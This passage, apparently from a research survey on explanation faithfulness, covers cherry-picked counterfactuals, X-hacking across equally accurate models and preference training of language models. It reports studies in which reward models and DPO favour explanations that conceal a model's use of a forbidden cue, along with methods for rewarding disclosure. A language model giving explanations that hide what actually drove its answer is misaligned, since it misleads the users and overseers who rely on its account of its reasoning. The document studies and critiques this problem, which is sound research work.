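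| How the explanation was chosen | Commonsense questions | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter succeeded in picking acceptable explanations, but an acceptable explanation is not necessarily faithful. Of the qualities that crowdworkers rated separately, grammar correlated most with acceptability (0.31) and adding new information correlated least (0.05). A version of the filter that was given only the explanation, without the question or answer, still picked an acceptable one for 47.3% of the commonsense questions. When the full filter overrode GPT-3's default explanation on these questions, its choices were more informative and supported the answer better, but were less factual.

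Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the correct answers and asked it to explain those rather than its own, because raters tend to mark down explanations of answers they disagree with. GPT-3 got only 50.8% of the commonsense questions right when it answered them itself, so for about half of them it was justifying an answer it would not have given. Crowdworkers rated those explanations about as highly as the others. For these questions, the filter selected the most convincing argument for a decision the model had not made. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use.

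*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) comes closer to measuring r. It compares four explanations for each question, one written before answering and one after by each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People rated how plausible each explanation was and used it to predict the model's answers to related questions. The prediction test could detect bad explanations, since accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the models had to argue for an answer they had rejected. But across the four explanations of a question, the average correlation between plausibility and prediction accuracy was only 0.012.

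Noisy ratings do not account for this, because the raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388 with one another. With ten candidates, t = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.012, choosing by plausibility would raise faithfulness by less than 0.001. That correlation is only a rough guide to choosing among one model's explanations, since the four candidates came from two models.

Human judgement can be a better guide to faithfulness when people and the model rely on the same evidence. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that highlights made by human annotators scored well on a test of faithfulness. It also found that models' own highlights correlated with those of attribution methods on tasks where particular words clearly determined the answer, but not reliably on tasks that required inferring what the text didn't state.

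This suggests that selecting explanations by human preference is reasonable only when the model works as people expect. A filter trained on which explanations people find acceptable would likely discard LIME's odd but probably faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier. The same concern applies to best-of-N sampling when the scoring model has learned from human preferences.

### Choosing the criterion last

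A provider can also look at the candidate explanations first, then choose a standard quality measure and select by it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that is not the best available under the criterion that actually applied. The paper shows how a provider can hide this by announcing a different criterion.

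In one example, a lender's model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved her if she had been a man with an income of €28,000. Another is that it would have approved her at age 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so the first is better if the criterion is the fewest changes. If the criterion is the smallest total distance after rescaling each feature, the second is better, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that preferred not to mention gender could give the second explanation.

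Hinns and colleagues used census data to test whether an auditor would notice this. The provider ran DiCE with ten random seeds and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or relationship. If the provider claimed to minimise distance, an auditor who reran the procedure could see that it had withheld better explanations. If it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases and discrepancies in only 8 of the first 100.

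An auditor who sees only quality scores is even less likely to notice that sensitive features were excluded. Hinns and colleagues made 100 paired comparisons between runs that could change any feature and runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so it looked better. DiCE stops at the first change that works, and its results varied so much with the random seed that the restriction was hard to detect.

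They recommend that providers publish their settings, and that rules either fix the seeds in advance or require results aggregated over many seeds. Even then, an auditor who reproduces an explanation learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other methods or criteria without disclosing them.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Averaging repeated runs of one method is better than selecting one of them. If the runs have independent random errors of equal typical size, the average of ten has a typical error about a third (1/√10) that of a single run. Averaging also requires no score for choosing among the runs, and it leaves the provider less room to search for a convenient result. But it cannot remove an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by unsuitable reference data.

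Averaging different methods is harder to justify. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites work that combines several methods' attributions into new ones that are more stable or agree better, but neither stability nor agreement guarantees faithfulness. In the loan example, averaging SHAP and one-at-a-time removal gives 22.5 points for missed payments, 17.5 for debt and 22 for the job change.

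| Infidelity (lower is better) | SHAP values | One-at-a-time removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 16.7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Removing all three together | 0 | 100 | 25 |

The average answers neither question exactly. It could be a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which question matters, but the matching method is better for someone who does. Averaging can also hide a disagreement about direction. When LIME and SHAP gave opposite signs to a patient's body mass index, an average could have put its influence near zero, which neither method had found.

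Some explanations cannot sensibly be averaged. Suppose an applicant would be approved in one counterfactual by opening a bank account and in another by investing more. The applicant cannot open half an account, and even when both changes can be halved, making half of each may not lead to approval. The provider can show both counterfactuals instead.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement between explanations by changing how the model is trained. They penalized neural networks during training when two methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, gave different attributions. On housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither method was part of the penalty. On electricity data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

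Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty may push a model towards a linear one, which would help explanations agree. In the loan example, SHAP and one-at-a-time removal would give identical results if the model didn't add the extra 10 points for having both missed payments and debt. The explanations then agree because the model has changed, and Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable.

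### Whose purpose the choice serves

Goethals and colleagues list three motives a provider might have for choosing an explanation against the reader's interests. The first is to avoid liability. A bank that discriminates could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, instead of disclosing that they would also have got it if they belonged to another demographic group. The second is to promote the provider's own beliefs or preferences, for example by giving unwelcome applicants advice they cannot follow. The third is to make a profit. A company could tell a rejected job applicant that they needed to know Python, and show an advert for a Python course next to the explanation.

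In each scenario the explanation is technically correct, and the harm comes from what it omits. The provider does not have to alter the model, although switching to an equally accurate one would give it more explanations to choose from. Goethals and colleagues present these scenarios as possibilities, not documented cases. The practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues studied mostly chose among explanations by habit or intuition, which can mislead readers unintentionally.

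Having a choice of explanations can also help the reader. Goethals and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates cooperative settings, where provider and reader want the same thing, from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model benefit from seeing several explanations, and *XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement between methods as a source of insight into the model. In the loan example, comparing SHAP with one-at-a-time removal reveals that missed payments and debt have a joint effect, which neither set of numbers shows alone.

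This defence is weaker in adversarial settings, where even a well-meaning provider may not know what the reader needs. A refused loan applicant who plans to apply again most needs to know what they can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision depended on their sex, even though that doesn't help them reapply. A lender that gives only one explanation has to guess which the applicant needs. Goethals and colleagues cite research suggesting that loan applicants can benefit from receiving several explanations.

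One proposal is for governments to agree in advance on which explanation method to use in each situation, with a say for the people affected and checks by independent auditors. Until then, providers would have to disclose their method and settings. Fixing the method would limit manipulation but could prevent providers from adapting explanations to the reader. A rule could avoid some of this loss by requiring providers to tell applicants the most useful change they can make, and to disclose any explanation showing that a different protected characteristic, such as sex, would have reversed the decision.

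## Choosing the model whose explanation is reported

Anyone who builds a model chooses it from many that would have performed about as well, and these models can rely on different features. Suppose a lender tests two models on a sample of past borrowers. The first predicts default for exactly the borrowers who have missed payments, and the second for exactly those who have a low credit rating. Each predicts default for half of the borrowers and is wrong about 10% of them. A correct explanation names only missed payments for the first model and only the credit rating for the second.

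Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the term Rashomon set for the models that do nearly as well as a reference model. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. If L(f) is the average error of model f, and ε is the tolerance, then:

Rashomon set = all models f for which L(f) ≤ L(reference) + ε

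Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the cases and seeing how much the model's error grows.

Model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / original error

Scrambling missed payments reduces the first model to guessing. Its error rises from 10% to 50%, so its reliance on missed payments is 5. Its reliance on the credit rating is 1, the value for no reliance. The second model has a reliance of 1 on missed payments and 5 on the credit rating.

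### Faithful to the model, misleading about the data

Both explanations in the example are faithful because each correctly describes its own model. AXE and the other attribution tests compare an explanation with the model it explains, so the lender's choice of model would not lower the explanation's score. The selection formula in the previous section does not apply here because it covers only explanations of a single model.

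The choice of model can still mislead people about the data. If the lender published the first model's explanation as evidence that credit ratings do not help predict default, it would be wrong, because the second model predicts default equally well from ratings alone. The choice can also mislead people about how typical an explanation is. If the lender uses the first model, it can truthfully tell an applicant, "Our model refused you because of missed payments," but it would be false to add that any accurate model would have done the same, because the second model would approve an applicant with missed payments and a good rating.

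Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction for SHAP values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that the right way to handle missing features depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data, with credit risk and biological discovery as examples. A refused applicant mainly needs to know about the model used in the decision, while a biologist usually explains a model to learn about biology.

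The most accurate model's explanation may not be typical of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from about 10,000 near-optimal trees. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset. When only the best 100 trees were used, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.64, respectively.

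More training data can reduce the disagreement between models' explanations. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared the SHAP values of several good models on five datasets. On three of the datasets, the explanations grew more alike as the training data increased. Explanations of models trained on fewer than 128 examples varied widely.

Disagreement between models can also affect applicants later. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, cites several studies in which counterfactual explanations from one good model often failed for another. An applicant who followed the lender's advice could be refused again if the lender had since changed models.

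### X-hacking

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) use the term "X-hacking" for searching among accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. The term is modelled on p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with statistically significant results. X-hacking can mislead even when the explanation is faithful to its model, unlike attacks that make the explanation method produce an unfaithful explanation.

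Sharma and colleagues measured how many models such a search could find on 23 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with its default settings and noted the feature with the largest average SHAP value. They then used an automated tool to try other models for an hour, optimizing only for accuracy. Among the models more accurate than the forest, they counted those in which the forest's top feature was no longer in the top three.

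On about a third of the datasets, they found no such model in the time available. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model had dropped the feature. This second result is less alarming than it may look, because a random forest with default settings is not a demanding baseline. If nearly all the better models differ from it, the forest's explanation is probably the unusual one, and a reader who sees one of the others gets a more typical explanation. An analyst has a real choice between explanations on datasets where only some of the better models drop the feature.

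In a second experiment, the search used explanations as well as accuracy. On 15 of the 23 datasets, it found a more accurate model whose three most important features did not include the forest's top feature. The search took less than six minutes on 14 of those 15. Sharma and colleagues also tried to reduce the importance of each dataset's top four features, and found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 features.

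The direction of an effect can depend on the model too. On heart disease data, the random forest and some other models showed no linear effect of height or a positive one. Several models more accurate than the forest showed a negative effect, so an analyst could publish any of these results without falsifying any numbers.

Sharma and colleagues trace the problem to redundancy. When two features carry much the same information, as missed payments and credit ratings do in the loan example, a model can rely on one instead of the other without losing accuracy. They add that this is impossible if all the features are independent, but that is true only of models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two independent features. A model that uses only the first is exactly as accurate as one that uses only the second, although a model that used both would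 be more accurate. An analyst who accepts lower accuracy can therefore choose between explanations even when no features are redundant.

The paper presents no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. To detect it, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the data train many plausible models and plot how important the feature in question is to each one. A published value at the extreme end of the plot may have come from X-hacking or from chance, since one honest analyst in 20 would land in the most extreme 5%. The comparison depends on whether the reviewer's models resemble those that analysts in the field would normally try. The reviewer can also check whether the code matches the published description and the field's usual practice.

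### A score for explanation hackability

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for how much choice of explanation a Rashomon set allows. They list each model's k most important features and find the feature that appears in the largest share of these lists.

Explanation hackability = 1 − (largest share of models that have any one feature in their top k)

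If the most widely shared feature is in the top k for 40% of the models, the score is 0.6. Woźnica and colleagues wrongly interpret a score of 0 as meaning that nobody can manipulate the explanation without giving up performance, and a score of 1 as meaning that some model supports any account of the important features an analyst might want.

The score cannot reach 1. Each model lists exactly k of the p features, so the shares for all the features add up to k and average k/p. The largest share is at least the average, so the score is at most 1 − k/p. With lists of three features, the maximum is 0.4 for a dataset with five features and 0.98 for one with 171. The same score can therefore be near the maximum on one dataset and far below it on another.

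A score of 0 shows only that all the models have one top feature in common. Suppose a lender has three equally good models. Missed payments are one of the two most important features in all three, and the other is debt in the first, a recent job change in the second, and sex in the third. The score is 0, but the lender can still avoid mentioning sex by reporting the explanation of either of the first two models. The score also doesn't measure the direction of a feature's effect, so it wouldn't reflect a disagreement like the one about height.

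Reporting the share for each feature would be more informative. In this example, the shares are 100% for missed payments and 33% for each of the others. The analyst can choose whether a feature appears whenever its share is above 0% and below 100%.

Woźnica and colleagues used the score to compare AutoGluon and H2O, two tools that build and select models automatically, on 28 datasets. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's score was close to 0 for most datasets. H2O's scores were higher and varied more, and this gap remained at larger tolerances. The researchers conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking.

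Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge two possible causes of the gap. They capped H2O at 20 models to avoid running out of memory, and they measured feature importance differently for the two tools. The limit of 1 − k/p cannot explain the gap, because both tools used the same datasets. The number of models matters because the score is based on the share of models that disagree, while an analyst needs only one suitable model. If two models disagree with all the rest about the most widely shared feature, the score is 0.2 in a set of ten and 0.02 in a set of 100, although the analyst has two alternatives in both cases. AutoGluon's sets were larger, so its lower scores do not show that its users have fewer explanations to choose from.

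### Selection by default settings

An analyst can select an explanation without looking at any alternatives. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The models differed in the patients they were trained on and in regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 divisions of the patients when the models were strongly regularised, but in none when they were weakly regularised.

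Genomics researchers often average explanations over many models and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated analysts who did this over a range of regularisation settings. On average, the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the list from the most similar single model. Which model was most similar depended mainly on where the analyst centred the range (rank correlation 0.92 across 350 simulated analysts). The gene HMGCS2 was missing from all 50 lists produced with a conventional range.

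For 43 of those 50 analysts, the list also mixed genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any model they had trained, so the list as a whole did not describe any model whose accuracy they had tested. In the loan example, the explanation remained faithful to the chosen model, but averaging over models can produce an explanation faithful to none of them.

Bensmail found a more severe case by reconstructing a published study and retraining its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The averaged list had 50 genes. The most similar model shared only 23 of them, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Bensmail recommends reporting the largest share of the list that any single model contains, which was 46% here. If this share is low, the list may not describe any real model. Even a high share does not show that the list is typical, because the analyst's settings may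 have determined which model it resembles.

### Reporting the range

An analyst can report the lowest and highest importance of a feature across the Rashomon set instead of one model's explanation. Fisher and colleagues call this range "model class reliance". They used it to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, by finding other models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models depended on those features as much as COMPAS did.

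A chart can show both the range and the model that the analyst would otherwise have reported. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots a line from the minimum to the maximum for each feature and marks the best model and the average. Readers can then see whether the best model is typical.

Ranges for separate features can hide how the features are related. In the loan example, reliance runs from 1 to 5 for both missed payments and the credit rating. If these are the only two features, a model that ignored both would be wrong at least 40% of the time, yet the ranges could suggest that a good model needs neither. Bensmail describes existing methods that map the importance of several features together, or that report only the comparisons that hold for every good model.

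The range also depends on which features the analyst measured. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show this with credit data in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. When the models could use only the percentage of a person's credit accounts that carried a balance, this feature seemed important, and its range excluded zero. After they added other features, the range included zero. Their method widens the range to allow for unmeasured features, but the analyst has to supply a limit on how much those features could matter.

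A wider tolerance also widens the range, so an analyst could make a feature's importance look uncertain by admitting worse models. Analysts should therefore report the tolerance. Even with a well-chosen range, a refused applicant still needs an explanation of the model the lender used.

### Registering the analysis and publishing the search

Analysts can limit their freedom to search by registering their plans in advance. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose doing this in two stages. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the features, how they will divide the data and how they will measure success. They register again after choosing a model but before testing it on held-out data. In interviews, Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers try the first version of the protocol on an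 example task. Several might have overstated their model's performance without it.

Registration is meant to protect estimates of accuracy. To prevent X-hacking, the plan would also need to name the explanation method, the result to be reported and the rule for choosing the final model. Sharma and colleagues add that it must cover all the models and settings that an automated tool might try. Although such a plan would prevent a search, the chosen model might still be atypical. A researcher who had registered a single strongly regularised model in Bensmail's experiment would probably have reported HMGCS2, with no sign that equally accurate models ignored it.

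Researchers can address this problem with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to find which choice affects the results most. For each choice, the method groups analyses that differ only in that choice, measures the spread of results within each group, and averages the spreads. The example below shows how many percentage points of risk four analyses might each attribute to missed payments.

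| Treatment of incomplete records | Random forest | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 | 8 |
| Fill in estimates | 22 | 10 |

Changing the model moves the result by 12 points in both rows, and changing the treatment of incomplete records moves it by 2 points in both columns. A reader who saw only the 20 would not know that it depended mostly on the choice of model. Rewolinski and colleagues also allow other summaries, such as the largest spread in any group, which can reveal a choice that usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one.

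Many researchers instead fit another model to the results of all the analyses and use its feature importances to rank the choices. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such models often fit poorly, so the ranking may not reflect how the choices affected the results.

A published search includes only the options its author chose to list. A lender that wanted to hide the role of sex could leave out every model in which sex ranked highly and present the rest as the complete set. Registering the list of options before seeing any explanations would make this harder, and an auditor with access to the data could run the options the lender left out.

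## Rewarding language models for explanations that people or graders prefer

Developers of language models also select explanations automatically, using a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to score each response. They use the scores to pick the response a user sees or to train the language model to write more responses like the high-scoring ones. When a response contains an answer and an explanation, the score covers both.

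### What a grader can see

A reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no information about how the language model computed the response. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications, and two versions of the model both write, "We declined your application because of missed payments." The first version relied on the missed payments and the second on the applicant's sex, so only the first explanation is faithful. A reward model or human grader given only the application and the letter has no basis for scoring the two explanations differently.

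Graders can still catch some unfaithful explanations from the text, such as one whose steps lead to a different answer from the one given. They can also favour kinds of explanation that tend to be faithful. But they cannot confirm that a particular explanation is faithful, so the effect on faithfulness depends on how their scores correlate with it, as in the earlier formula for selection.

That correlation can be negative when a prompt forbids something that would help. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) used a reward model to score responses to 200 maths problems whose prompts included worked solutions and told the model not to use them. Correct responses that admitted using the solutions scored lower on average than correct responses that did not mention them. Without the instruction, correct responses scored highly either way. Penalising an admitted breach of instructions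 is reasonable, but the reward model could not detect hidden breaches, so responses that copied the solutions without saying so scored higher than those that admitted it.

### How best-of-N and preference training work

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the model. For each prompt, the developer supplies a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, and training reduces this loss:

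Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β limits how far training moves the model from π₀. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

If the preferences follow a reward score r, this training would ideally multiply each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Small differences in score can therefore have large effects. Suppose 20% of a model's explanations admit using a forbidden cue, these score 0.2 lower than the rest, and β is 0.1. The share of explanations containing an admission would fall from 20% to about 3%. Best-of-16 could reduce it further. If every admission scored below every other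 response, users would see one only when all 16 responses contained an admission, which would almost never happen.

### Math Book and BiasQA

Ferreira and colleagues built two tasks in which the prompt contains a cue to a particular answer but forbids the model from using that cue. In Math Book, the model answers 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt includes a "book" of three problems and two solutions, including one to the problem the model must answer. In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in 315 sentences with a male or female pronoun. The cue is a profession, such as "toolmaker", and the prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes.

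To measure how much the model relied on the cue, they made a second version of each prompt, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the cue makes correct or stereotyped answers more common, a similar share of explanations should acknowledge it.

They tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and two reward models from Skywork. The results below are for the larger model of each type. A third Llama model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the cue.

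| | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct with the cue | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct without the cue | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: gap | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Math Book: cue acknowledged | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped with the cue | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped without the cue | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: gap | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
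| BiasQA: cue acknowledged | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the reward model promoted deceptive explanations in both tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for BiasQA. When they removed the profession, selection hardly changed the share of stereotyped answers, so most of the increase with the profession present must have come from that cue. Acknowledgement of the cue also rose, but by less than half as much. The true rates of acknowledgement are probably lower than reported, because the judging model's labels matched the researchers' only 79% of the time and it tended to report acknowledgements that were not there. It did so in 9.8% of single responses to prompts that named no profession.

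In Math Book, accuracy rose 18.4 points with the cue and 22.2 points without it, so the reward model was largely picking out correct solutions. The fall in acknowledgement was two or three responses out of 254, within the variation between repeated runs.

The narrower gap does not show that selection reduced reliance on the cue either, because accuracy was approaching 100%. The cue eliminated 43% of the errors in single responses and 70% in the best of 16. For the smaller Llama model, which had more room to improve, the gap widened from 11.8 to 17.5 points. Math Book does clearly show that explanations almost never acknowledged a cue with a large effect, but this was already true before selection.

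Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual explanations as unfaithful if the answer was correct or stereotyped with the cue, the explanation did not acknowledge the cue, and the answer was no longer correct or stereotyped without the cue. This count rose with N, but they compared the best of N responses generated with the cue to a random response generated without it. Selection would raise the count even if the cue had no effect. Without the cue, the best of 16 responses was correct 78.6% of the time and a random response 56.4%, so the best response would be correct and the random one wrong on at least 22% of problems.

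### DPO on the same tasks

For DPO, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training prompt and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. In Math Book, this gave clearer evidence than best-of-N. With the larger reward model, the accuracy of the trained model's most likely response rose from 74.8% to 81.6% with the cue but only from 56.7% to 57.7% without it, so nearly all the improvement depended on having the solution in the prompt. Acknowledgement of the cue rose from 1.6% to 4.3%, far too little to reflect the cue's effect on accuracy.

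The gap between the two versions widened in seven of eight comparisons across both tasks, both reward models and two ways of sampling answers. The effect on unfaithful explanations was less consistent. In BiasQA, their share rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with the larger reward model but fell slightly, to 13.2%, with the smaller one. These counts are fairer than those for best-of-N because the researchers sampled answers with and without the cue in the same way.

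### Giving the reward model causal evidence

Ferreira and colleagues also tried to give the reward model the information it lacked. For each response, they sampled another response to the same prompt with the cue removed. If the answers differed, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the first response before scoring it. They did this whether or not the explanation already mentioned the cue, so that using the cue without mentioning it would also lower the reward.

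They tried two rules for adding the sentence. Under the broad rule, they added it whenever the answers with and without the cue differed. Under the targeted rule, they added it only when the cue changed the answer to the correct or stereotyped one. This rule requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

Under best-of-16, the broad rule closed 9% of the gap in Math Book and 32% in BiasQA, while the targeted rule closed 41% and 71%. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the wording alone does not explain these results. However, some of the targeted rule's success in Math Book came from penalising only correct answers, which lowers accuracy whether or not those answers relied on the cue. The penalised answers included some that the model could have reached without the cue but happened to miss in the comparison response.

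Acknowledgement of the cue barely changed under either rule. The reward model mostly filtered out answers that depended on the cue, rather than favoring explanations that acknowledged it. This is suitable when the prompt forbids using the cue, but it would not help a reader when the model is allowed to use a factor and only needs to disclose it.

The table shows the results of DPO with the larger reward model, for the most likely response.

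| Training | Math Book gap | Math Book unfaithful | BiasQA gap | BiasQA unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 18.1 points | 24.8% | 4.8 points | 13.7% |
| Ordinary scores | 23.9 points | 27.2% | 17.6 points | 20.8% |
| Broad rule | 24.4 points | 28.3% | 9.8 points | 10.7% |
| Targeted rule | 18.6 points | 23.6% | 9.4 points | 12.3% |

Both rules helped in BiasQA, but only the targeted rule helped in Math Book. The benefits hardly carried over when Ferreira and colleagues gave the Math Book models 300 software questions in the same format. The targeted rule narrowed the gap in three of four comparisons, by less than three points each time, and acknowledgement stayed about the same. The method also requires developers to know which cue to remove, although Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find and rewrite sensitive parts of a prompt.

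### Rewarding disclosure when a cue matters

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded a model for disclosing cues that changed its answers. The model had to answer first and then explain its answer. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned a cue that had changed the answer, or left out a cue that had not, and 0 otherwise.

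One kind of cue was a random word inserted into the question. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" before "stayed" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", its explanation should mention the word. The other kind was an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favoured a wrong answer.

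Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If half the cues changed the answer, this equals:

Correlation = (a − b) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

Here a is the share of explanations that mention a cue that mattered, b is the share that mention a cue that did not matter, and p is the average of a and b. The correlation is a stricter measure than the acknowledgement rate. Karvonen and colleagues' training would have lowered the correlation from 0.18 to 0.01, because it left Qwen3-8B citing cues almost equally often whether or not they mattered.

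The table gives the correlations before and after training. The models had trained on other questions from the familiar datasets, but on none from the new ones.

| Cue and model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Opinion, Qwen3-8B | 0.06 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.69 |
| Random word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 to 0.54 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen3-8B | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

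The gains carried over to new datasets for opinions, but hardly at all for random words. This may be because a model can often infer whether an opinion changed its answer without using any information about its own computation. If its answer matches the teacher's wrong answer, the opinion probably changed it. A model that learned to mention the teacher whenever it agreed with the teacher would score well on any dataset, but no similar rule works for random words. Mentioning the teacher by this rule would still give readers useful information, but the model's high score would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

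Training on one kind of cue transferred little to the other. Cheah and colleagues single out a correlation of 0.18 for Llama as a sign of transfer, but the paper's text and table differ on which kind of cue that model was trained on. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. These models got better at answering that question but still did not mention the cues in their explanations.

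Some of the measured gains may not reflect better explanations. Cheah and colleagues labelled which cues mattered by testing each model before training, and they caution that the trained model's answers may have drifted towards those labels. They also counted any appearance of the inserted word as a mention. In one case, they added the word "tutorially" to an answer option about giving directions. The trained Llama model earned the reward by writing that the person would not worry about organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion, without indicating that the word had changed its answer.

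### Explaining the reward model

The same approach can produce explanations of reward models. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a single feature of the higher-scoring response, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

To test an explanation, another language model adds the feature it names to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. Adding the feature should raise the score, and removing it should lower the score. In an example that sorted animals into predators and prey, adding bullet points or labels raised one response's score by 1.21, and removing them lowered the other's by 0.78. He et al. then used DPO to favour explanations that passed both tests over those that did not.

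Training raised the share of explanations that passed in both directions from 32.3% to 48.4% on new pairs of responses when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model explained one of the reward models. This was the highest share among nine combinations of reward model and explaining model, so more than half the explanations still failed in every combination. He and colleagues counted any change in the expected direction as a pass, however small, so some irrelevant features may have passed by chance.

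This test closely resembles the training signal, so it does not show whether the gains carry over to a different kind of test. He and colleagues also ran a prediction test, in which a language model used only the named feature to guess which response had scored higher. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 91.6%. But an explanation can pass by correctly describing any difference between the responses. If the better-scoring response was also the longer one, "gives a longer answer" would pass even if length did not affect the reward model's scores.

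The explanations did reveal features that could affect which explanations a reward model selects. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, these features included padding, polished wording, more assertive phrasing and precise-sounding ranges of uncertainty. In a demonstration, He and colleagues changed "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", which sounds firmer but adds no information. An editor could make changes like these to any explanation without making it more faithful.

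They retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. This training would make a reward model's scores depend less on style, but the scores would still be based only on the text.

### Training on one test and measuring with others

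In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues looked most directly at whether gains on one faithfulness test carry over to others. For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the best-scoring chain to the worst. They then measured the trained model with the other tests. The study is also a chapter of Sun's thesis.

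Four of the tests measure how much the probability of the original answer changes when the chain of thought is cut short, replaced with dots, given an inserted mistake or paraphrased. That probability should fall after the first three edits but stay the same after a paraphrase. A fifth test trains the model to forget the content of one step and checks whether its answer changes. The sixth, used only for measurement, compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the chain of thought.

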